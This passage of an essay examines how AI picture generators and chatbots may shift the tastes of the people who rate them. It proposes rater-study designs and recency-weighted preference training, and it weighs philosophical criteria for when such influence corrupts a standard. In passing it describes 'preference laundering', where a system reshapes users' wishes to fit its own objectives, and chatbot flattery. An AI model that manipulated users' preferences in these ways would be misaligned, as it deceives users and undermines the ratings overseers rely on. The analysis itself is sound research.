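It is unclear whether adjusting for formatting improves the ranking. The adjustment removes a bias if bold type wins votes whatever the answer says, but it removes part of a real difference in quality if better models organize their answers more clearly. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven tests of ability. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven than the raw ranking did, but the differences were too uncertain to show which ranking is better.

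The researchers propose an experiment that varies the formatting and keeps the content the same. This would show whether bold type wins votes, but not whether it should. Bold type is a distraction if the aim is to find the more accurate answer. But if the aim is to find the answer that is more pleasant to read, voters' liking for bold type may be part of what makes an answer good, and adjusting for it could remove some of the quality the votes are meant to measure.

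There is a better reason to discount a feature if people like it only at first glance. In the full model, using more bold type was associated with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning in votes after a single question, but only 3.1 percent higher odds in votes after longer conversations. The association with vocabulary was nearly the same in both groups. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. If an experiment confirmed that bold type appeals less to people as they spend more time with the responses, a standard based on attentive reading would give it less weight.

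Researchers could use the same formula to measure changes in taste. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate one weight for each feature over the whole period, but the weight could be estimated separately for each month, using the same voters and unchanged models. If the weight for bold type fell from 0.17 to 0.05, the voters would probably have come to like bold type less, and a general rise in strictness could not explain the fall. A study of pictures would use gloss as the feature.

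### Separating improvement from drift

In the picture panel's case, the January pictures are the frozen reference, and their average went from 3.4 in January to 3.6 when the panel rescored them in December. The rise from 3.4 to the new pictures' 4.1 then splits into two parts:

$$4.1 - 3.4 = \underbrace{(4.1 - 3.6)}_{\text{new against old pictures, in December}} + \underbrace{(3.6 - 3.4)}_{\text{old pictures, December against January}}$$

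The company could correctly report either of two results, depending on which panel's taste it uses to compare the pictures. By December's taste, the new pictures are 0.5 better and the drift is 0.2. By January's, they are 0.3 better and the drift is 0.4, because the January panel would have given the December pictures 3.7. The rise in a price index likewise depends on whether it uses the old shopping basket or the new one.

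The company can't observe the 3.7, because the December pictures didn't exist in January, but it can estimate that figure if the reference covers more than one style. Suppose half of the January pictures were glossy and half were matte, and all the December pictures are glossy.

| | In January | In December |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen glossy pictures | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Frozen matte pictures | 3.3 | 3.3 |
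| All frozen pictures | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| New pictures, all glossy | 3.7 (estimate) | 4.1 |

The old glossy pictures gained 0.4 and the matte ones gained nothing. If the new pictures benefited from the taste for gloss as much as the old glossy ones did, the January panel would have given them 4.1 − 0.4 = 3.7. The average reference score of 3.6 hides this because it combines the two styles.

To find the induced shift, the company needs people who did not spend the year looking at its pictures. If such a group raised its marks for the frozen glossy pictures only from 3.5 to 3.6, the remaining 0.3 of the drift is the induced shift.

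### A design for aesthetic taste

A company could combine these methods in a year-long study of its raters. It would start with a fixed set of about 60 works, half glossy and half matte. People would have made half of the works in each style, and image generators the other half. If verdicts on these works change, better pictures or easier prompts can't be the cause. A few extra works should have known flaws, such as a six-fingered hand, as Chen and colleagues suggest for tests of chatbot answers. If raters find more of these flaws at the end of the year than at the start, they are looking more closely, so lower marks needn't mean that their standards have risen. Raters shouldn't see predicted ratings or be told who made a work.

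Some judges would take part in both January and December, so a change in their verdicts can't come from a change in who is judging. But in December they may like the test works more, or be bored with them, because they have seen them before. The company should therefore also recruit fresh judges for each round, in the same way and from the same places. Fresh judges can't show that any individual has changed, but they won't have seen the works before.

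The company would randomly assign the returning judges to two groups. One would score the generator's pictures every week. The other would score an equally large and varied set of pictures by photographers and illustrators, so that both groups got the same practice. The difference between the groups would estimate the generator's own effect. Hardly anyone can avoid AI pictures altogether, so the comparison group would still see some elsewhere. If it picked up some of the same taste from them, the difference would understate the total effect of AI pictures.

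In each test, judges would choose between a glossy and a matte work of the same subject, then say whether each was good enough to hang on a wall. The choice shows which style they prefer, and the second answer shows whether they have become more or less demanding. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar pair of questions for chatbots.

Paired choices don't suit every judgment. The community leaders who rated images of disabled people found it hard to compare different kinds of failure, such as a picture that made a disabled adult look childish and one that left out the disability, so the researchers used single ratings. Choosing would be easier if the paired works matched in subject and technical quality, and judges should be able to answer that they have no preference.

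Everyone would repeat the first test after two weeks to show how much verdicts vary when little has happened. They would also repeat the last test two months after the weekly scoring ended. If the preference for gloss had disappeared by then, it would probably have been a passing effect of the work, but a preference that remained would be much better evidence of a change in taste.

| Result of the December test | Likeliest explanation |
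|---|---|
| Choices are unchanged, but fewer works are good enough | Judges have become stricter or more observant |
| Every group chooses gloss more often, including fresh judges | Something outside the study has changed taste |
| Both returning groups choose gloss more often, but fresh judges don't | Judges have changed through taking part, for instance by getting to know the test works |
| Only the group that scored the generator's pictures chooses gloss more often | The generator's pictures have shifted that group's preferences |

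Real results could be a mixture of these. The company could tell how large each effect was by comparing the groups, as long as it also followed up the judges who stopped scoring.

### Training on recent preferences

A company that finds drift has to decide which votes to train its system on. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving old votes less weight. Their method extends direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. It multiplies the influence of a vote from period *t* by

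$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where *T* is the present and *γ* sets how fast old votes lose their influence. With monthly periods and *γ* at 0.7, last month's votes count in full, the previous month's count 70 percent, and votes from a year ago count about 2 percent.

Son and colleagues tested this on simulated drift, for example by using one reward model to choose the preferred answers in older data and another in newer data. Their method did better than ordinary training when preferences drifted, and about as well when they did not.

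The weights depend only on the date of a vote, so the method treats a shift caused by the generator like any other change. Suppose the panel chooses the glossy picture in 50 percent of pairs in the first month, and the share rises by one point a month to 61 percent in the twelfth. A reward model that gives every vote equal weight would learn a preference of 55.5 percent. With *γ* at 0.7, it would learn 58.8 percent. If the generator caused three quarters of the rise, the panel would have reached only about 53 percent without it. Discounting old votes therefore brings the training closer to what the panel likes now, but further from what the panel would have liked without the generator.

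The generator would then make more gloss, which could further strengthen the panel's taste for it. This is a problem only if the company wants to exclude its own influence. The method does what it should by the present public's standard, and Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the ones that matter most.

A company that wanted to exclude its own influence could train on recent votes from the less exposed comparison group. It would have fewer votes and would lose whatever the panel had learned to appreciate in the generator's pictures.

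## Which influences corrupt the standard

A company that excludes its own influence when it counts votes treats that influence as contamination. But teachers, critics and artists also change people's taste, and they usually get credit for it. So one should ask whether a change in taste can be corruption at all before blaming an AI system for corrupting the standard.

In an 1815 essay, the poet William Wordsworth wrote that every great and original author has had "the task of creating the taste by which he is to be enjoyed". Critics had attacked his poems for years, so he had a personal interest in believing this, but it is plausible. Readers used to ornate verse may find plain poems about country people flat. They would then be judging the poems by the habits Wordsworth was trying to change.

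The picture company could argue in its defence that the panel's January taste had causes too, so the December taste is not corrupt just because the generator partly caused it.

This defence shows that causing a taste is not in itself a fault, but not that every way of causing one is acceptable. Many people who agree with Wordsworth would still object to the pill that made everyone love the jetty, and he probably would have too. He thought that bad poetry had always attracted more eager admirers than good, and that a poet creates taste by getting readers to use their own powers, which nobody can do for them. It is hard to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones without first deciding which taste is better.

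In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible changes of preference from manipulation. They describe two kinds of preference that ratings don't record. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing that one liked opera. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences come about. For example, someone who wishes to like opera may welcome lessons but refuse hypnosis. They call for a new field of research to work out which changes are permissible. Several proposed criteria could help, but each has counterexamples.

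### Helping people notice more

A music teacher plays a quartet and points out that the viola is answering the first violin. The student hears it and likes the piece more. This seems to be the best kind of influence, because the student is now responding to something in the music. Hume expected good critics to help people in the same way. To check that it worked, the teacher could see whether the student hears such exchanges in a quartet they haven't discussed.

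In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. An influence undermines autonomy if it is covert, meaning that it explains a person's preference only as long as the person doesn't know that it does. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. People who learn about the frames may find another reason to want ice cream, or may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference that those people sincerely hold.

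A cause can be unknown without being covert in this sense. Familiarity often affects people's tastes without their noticing. The students in Cutting's lectures probably didn't know that they preferred certain paintings because they had glimpsed them more often. But familiarity can also work when people are aware of it. Plenty of people know that they love a song because they grew up with it, and they love it anyway.

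People can also learn to notice more and end up with narrower taste. Suppose a generator makes pictures without film grain, and its developer publishes a guide to spotting grain in photographs. Readers get better at seeing grain, which is really there, but they begin to dislike a century of good photographs because of it. One reply is to require that an influence make people more perceptive in general, including about the influencer's own work. The music teacher would meet this requirement, but the guide would not.

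However, that requirement is too strict for many ordinary changes in taste. People come to love the accent of a town they have moved to without becoming more perceptive about accents. Greater perception is good evidence that a change was innocent, but its absence is only weak evidence that the change was corrupting.

A weaker requirement is that the influence should not work through falsehood. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how AI systems may change preferences. One of them, epistemic integrity, forbids changes that are expected to make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This would rule out telling viewers that a famous photographer took a generated picture, but not the pill, because the people who took it still see the jetty as it is.

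### What the earlier person would have accepted

Another criterion is whether people have a say over what they will become. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. These answers concern open persuasion, but people who object to that would presumably object to hidden persuasion too.

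But people can refuse a change out of ignorance or prejudice, as the Parisians of 1860 might have refused to learn to love Monet. The criterion works better if it applies to the process instead of the result. The Parisians could have agreed to visit some exhibitions without agreeing in advance to like anything.

But a person's views about the process have causes too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. She might therefore welcome any influence that made her more obedient. Friedman argues that the woman may be more autonomous if she acts on her reluctance and revises her wish to be rid of it.

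A rater who has used one company's products for years might likewise be content to let that company keep shaping their taste. If the rater's earlier consent always decides whether an influence corrupts the standard, whoever influenced the rater first has an advantage over everyone who comes later.

### What the later person endorses

One could instead ask the person who has the new taste, since only that person knows what it is like to have it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. In Pettigrew's (2022) paraphrase of the test, in *Nudging for changing selves*, a nudge is legitimate if the person would afterwards assent to it, given all the evidence, plenty of time and freedom from irrational biases.

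The cinema's hidden frames might fail this test once people knew about them. But Pettigrew describes a nudge that passes the test when it shouldn't. The government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting a child. The new parent bonds with the child, comes to prefer being a parent, and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes because it created the preference that the parent now uses to judge it.

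Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that people's own judgment of whether a nudge made them better off is an ambiguous test when the nudge produced their later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that after a life-changing experience people might be happy whichever option they had chosen. Their happiness then gives no reason to favor one option over the other.

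The weakness is easy to see in terms of probability. An endorsement is evidence that a change was legitimate only if people endorse legitimate changes more often than corrupting ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{endorsed})}{P(\text{corrupting} \mid \text{endorsed})} = \frac{P(\text{legitimate})}{P(\text{corrupting})} \times \frac{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{legitimate})}{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{corrupting})}$$

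Suppose a change is equally likely to be legitimate or corrupting, and 95 percent of people endorse legitimate changes. If corrupting influences did not affect how people judge the result, perhaps 20 percent would endorse corrupting changes. An endorsement would raise the probability that the change was legitimate from 50 to 83 percent. But if corrupting influences also make people like the result, 90 percent might endorse corrupting changes, and an endorsement would raise the probability only to 51 percent.

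Pettigrew connects the problem to what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning (Harman 2009, *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*). This reasoning can fail, though it seems harmless when it gets someone off the sofa for a run. In Pettigrew's version of one of Harman's cases, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child who faces no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice, so her future gladness is no reason to conceive now.

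It helps to ask people about the influence separately from its result. Someone who took the pill could say, "I love the jetty, but I'm sorry that it took a drug." Similarly, Pettigrew says we should ask people who were nudged whether they are glad of the nudge as well as the choice. Their answer about the influence is informative as long as the influence hasn't also changed what they think about being influenced.

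Getting people's approval both before and after their tastes change doesn't fully solve the problem. Pettigrew describes someone who values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they would value the two at 12 and 8. They would favor adoption at both times, yet would have been much happier with their life if they had never adopted. Similarly, an eager student might never regret taking a wine course that leaves them unable to enjoy most wine.

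Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, becoming a parent scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. That is less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate.

Surprisingly, the method could count an influence as legitimate because it makes people love the result intensely. The happy parent values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8 before adopting, and parenthood at 128 afterwards. With the same weights, parenthood scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge is legitimate after all. Any later value above 24 would have been enough. Someone could avoid this result here by giving the later self less than a thirtieth of the weight, but Pettigrew admits that many people have never settled on any weights.

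Kanwal and Tran include a constraint called reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. On its own, this has the same weakness as the nudge test, since a system could change those final preferences. Kanwal and Tran also call for inner coherence, meaning little conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values. But a system could achieve that in the wrong way. If someone values long novels but keeps watching short clips, it could remove the conflict by making them stop caring about novels.

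### Exposure to rivals

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they have adjusted to what is available (*Sour grapes*, 2016, a chapter of a book first published in 1983). If we measure welfare by satisfied wants, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't make it worse off. But the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it expected not to get them, so its contentment can hardly justify withholding them.

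A viewer whose feed has shown only glossy pictures for two years may also be content. The fox's preference comes from believing that the grapes are out of reach, whereas the viewer may never have thought about matte pictures. In both cases, though, the limited options may explain the contentment. One can test this by putting the grapes within reach, or by adding matte pictures to the feed for a few months.

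Adjusting to limited options isn't always a fault. Colburn contrasts the fox with people who adjust knowingly, a process philosophers call character planning. A music lover who can't afford concerts might decide to learn to love recordings. That preference has adapted to circumstances too, but the listener can explain truthfully how it came about.

Exposure to rival works doesn't reliably show whether a taste is corrupt. The people who took the pill would still love the jetty after a month in the Louvre, while a good taste, such as one for quiet music, might not last long beside louder music. Wordsworth thought that the qualities that dazzle people at first are different from those that have a lasting influence, so a longer trial might be fairer to quiet music. But somebody has to choose the rivals, and a long trial can change people's taste.

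The test is therefore most useful when people give up a taste quickly. If the viewer turns to matte pictures as soon as the feed includes them, the narrow feed was probably keeping the old choices in place. If the viewer keeps choosing glossy ones, the preference could be either considered or entrenched.

### Whether people can go back

When nobody can tell whether a change is for the better, we have good reason to prefer one that people can undo. Kanwal and Tran include this idea in a constraint they call empowerment under uncertainty. Under this constraint, the less sure a system is of what a person wants, the more it should preserve the person's ability to shape their own future, including what they come to believe and want.

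Yet some of the best changes are hard to reverse. A student who has learned to hear when a singer is flat can't easily stop hearing it. And some bad influences are easy to reverse, such as a chatbot's flattery. A company could let users turn it off at any time and still profit because few of them would want to.

It may be better to judge an influence by what people lose. A course on Bartók adds to students' pleasures if they can still enjoy pop songs afterward, but it replaces some of them if it makes pop unbearable. People can also lose access to things they would still enjoy. If generated pictures put most illustrators out of work, someone who tires of the glossy generated style may find few alternatives, even if their own taste would have recovered within a week.

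### Who gains

Franklin and colleagues draw on a distinction between nudges and "sludge", which refers to techniques that change people's behavior to serve whoever uses them. Some sludge makes it slow or complicated for people to act in their own interest. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a related danger, preference laundering, in which a system's own objectives become its users' preferences over prolonged interaction. The system then seems to serve its users' wishes, although it has shaped those wishes to suit its objectives.

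A party that profits from a change has a reason to promote it whether or not it is good for anyone else, but gain is a poor test of whether an influence is corrupt. By that test, Wordsworth's influence would count as corrupt because he wanted readers for his poems, and so would the influence of every music teacher who charges for lessons. A prankster who put the pill in the water supply for no reward would pass the test. So would the generator in Wei and colleagues' model, where taste drifts although the training doesn't reward the drift.

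Whether the influencer gains matters less than whether the gain depends on which taste people acquire. A teacher usually gets the same fee whether the student ends up preferring Brahms or Bartók, but a company with an AI picture generator does better if its panel of judges comes to like the kind of picture the generator makes. This doesn't prove that the panel's new taste is bad, but it is a reason to let somebody else decide whether the change was an improvement.

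### Losses that no individual suffers

All of these criteria apply to one person at a time, so they can miss harm to a shared standard. Suppose a town has 1,000 people and ten styles of picture, each the favourite of 100 people. Over several years, everyone comes to prefer glossy pictures. They enjoy these as much as they enjoyed their old favourites, they know how their taste changed, and they can still enjoy other pictures well enough. Nobody has a complaint about the change in their own taste.

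The town has still lost something, because a printmaker who needs 50 devoted buyers for woodcuts no longer has them, and the town's judges now tend to miss the same things. Suppose admirers of any one style have a 10 percent chance of seeing the merit in an unfamiliar kind of picture, independently of admirers of other styles. The chance that at least one group will see it is about 65 percent with ten groups, but 10 percent with one. People who move to the town later would have less to learn from its judgments, though they had no say in the change.

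Asking each person for consent isn't enough, because people can consent to a change in their own taste but not to what others lose by it. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less varied. People's tastes could likewise become more alike even if each person is content. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that considering each person separately can't solve problems that involve many people.

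Variety isn't always worth protecting. A choir, for example, is better off if its members agree about what is in tune. A system could also preserve variety among people by giving each of them a different narrow feed. The town would then keep all ten styles, but hardly anyone could appreciate more than one. A test of variety should therefore measure both the range of things each person can enjoy and the differences between people.

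### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to five kinds of influence. The course is voluntary and for adults. The platform behind the feed repeats one style without telling users, and earns money when they keep watching. The false ratings are inflated predictions of how much someone will like a film. Chatbot vocabulary is words people pick up from a chatbot, and the stricter raters are people who demand more of chatbots' answers than they used to. The entries are judgments based on these descriptions and the available evidence.

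| Criterion | Music course | Feed that repeats one style | False predicted ratings | Chatbot vocabulary | Raters who grow stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people notice more | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |
| Earlier self would accept it | Yes | Doubtful | No | Some would | Probably |
| Later self endorses it, knowing the cause | Yes | Possibly, but weak evidence | No | Some do | Probably |
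| Survives exposure to rivals | Probably | Untested | Doubtful | For some words | Probably |
| People can go back | Only partly | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Influencer does not gain | No, the teacher earns a fee | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Preserves variety among judges | If the syllabus is varied | Not if everyone gets the same style | Unclear | Speech becomes more alike | Probably |
| Where the criteria disagree | People welcome it, but it is hard to undo and someone profits | People may be glad of it, but the platform profits and variety may fall | It is easy to undo, but fails most other tests | It is harmless to each speaker, but may reduce variety | Raters may accept it, but may be no more perceptive |

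The music course shows that a good influence can fail two criteria, reversibility and the absence of gain. Treating them as strict requirements would rule out much of education. Failing one is better treated as a reason to examine the change more closely.

False ratings fail nearly every criterion, but it isn't clear that they corrupt anyone's taste. In Adomavicius and colleagues' experiments, false ratings changed the scores people gave, but nobody tested whether they changed what people liked. False ratings can therefore corrupt a company's record of its judges' taste while the taste itself remains sound.

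Picking up a chatbot's words seems to be mostly ordinary language change. It needn't make anyone more perceptive, but the same is true of picking up a friend's words. The main objection is to the collective effect, because far more people talk to one company's software than to any one friend.

The stricter raters have become better judges if they are noticing more. If they only demand more, they may, like the wine student, enjoy less than they used to, even though nobody has deceived them or profited at their expense.

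The feed is the hardest case because so many of its entries are uncertain. Researchers could fill in some of them by testing whether the feed's users see more in unfamiliar glossy pictures than other people do, and whether they keep their preference when the feed becomes more varied. They could also tell users what the feed had been doing and ask what they thought of it.

The criteria serve different purposes, so counting passes and failures wouldn't settle these cases. Three criteria bear most directly on whether an influence corrupted people's taste: whether it sharpened their perception, whether it deceived them, and whether it had to stay hidden from them. Exposure to rivals and being able to turn back limit the damage if we misjudge this. Who gains is relevant to who should decide, and variety is relevant to what other people lose.

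### Freezing the standard or letting it move

A company could avoid these judgments by freezing the standard before its system has influenced anyone. But a frozen standard keeps any prejudices the public had at the time. For example, a portrait scorer trained on one year's ratings and never updated will keep rewarding the faces those raters preferred, even if the public comes to see beauty in faces the raters marked down. Kanwal and Tran concede a similar problem with measuring a system's influence against what would have happened without it. They think this comparison suits attempts to limit manipulation but is inadequate when people's existing preferences contribute to harms such as discrimination.

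A system that keeps serving people's old tastes may prevent them from developing new ones, so freezing the standard isn't neutral either. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

However, if the standard moves with the panel, the induced shift of 0.3 points counts as quality, so the company is helping to set the standard by which its own work is judged.

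Kanwal and Tran's fifth constraint, bounded influence, is a compromise. It lets preferences change but limits how far and how fast a system may move them. Let *θ* (theta) with a bar be a person's expected preferences in period *t*, either with the system or under a chosen baseline, and let *d* be the distance between the two. The constraint then requires

$$\sum_{t} d\big(\bar\theta_t^{\,\text{system}},\, \bar\theta_t^{\,\text{baseline}}\big) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad d\big(\bar\theta_t^{\,\text{system}},\, \bar\theta_t^{\,\text{baseline}}\big) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t,$$

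where *B* is the total budget and *δ* (delta) is the largest gap the system may cause in any period.

Suppose the generator's effect on the panel's liking for gloss grows by 0.025 points a month and reaches 0.3 in the twelfth. The monthly gaps then add up to 1.95. If the effect had jumped to 0.3 in the first month and stayed there, they would have added up to 3.6. The gradual shift would fit within a budget of 2 and the sudden one would exceed it, although both change the panel's liking for gloss by the same amount in the end. The slower change gives people more time to notice it and object.

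But these limits apply whether or not a change is good. A course that raised a student's liking for string quartets by a full point in its first month and kept it there would use up the same budget in two months. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline to suit the setting, such as a human tutor for an educational AI system. That is sensible, but it means deciding which influences are normal before measuring whether the system's influence is excessive.

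The company could also let the standard change but give other people control over it. It could ask an independent body, such as a museum, to recruit judges with no stake in the company. Over several months, these judges would see equal numbers of the generator's pictures and of rival pictures in other styles, without learning who or what made them. If they came to prefer the generator's pictures, the company would have some reason to update its standard. It would still keep the January pictures as a frozen reference.

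This arrangement would allow for an artist like Wordsworth, whose readers needed time to appreciate him, without letting the company both create the taste and certify it. Its weak point is the choice of judges and rival pictures, and judges who have seen few AI pictures will become harder to find.
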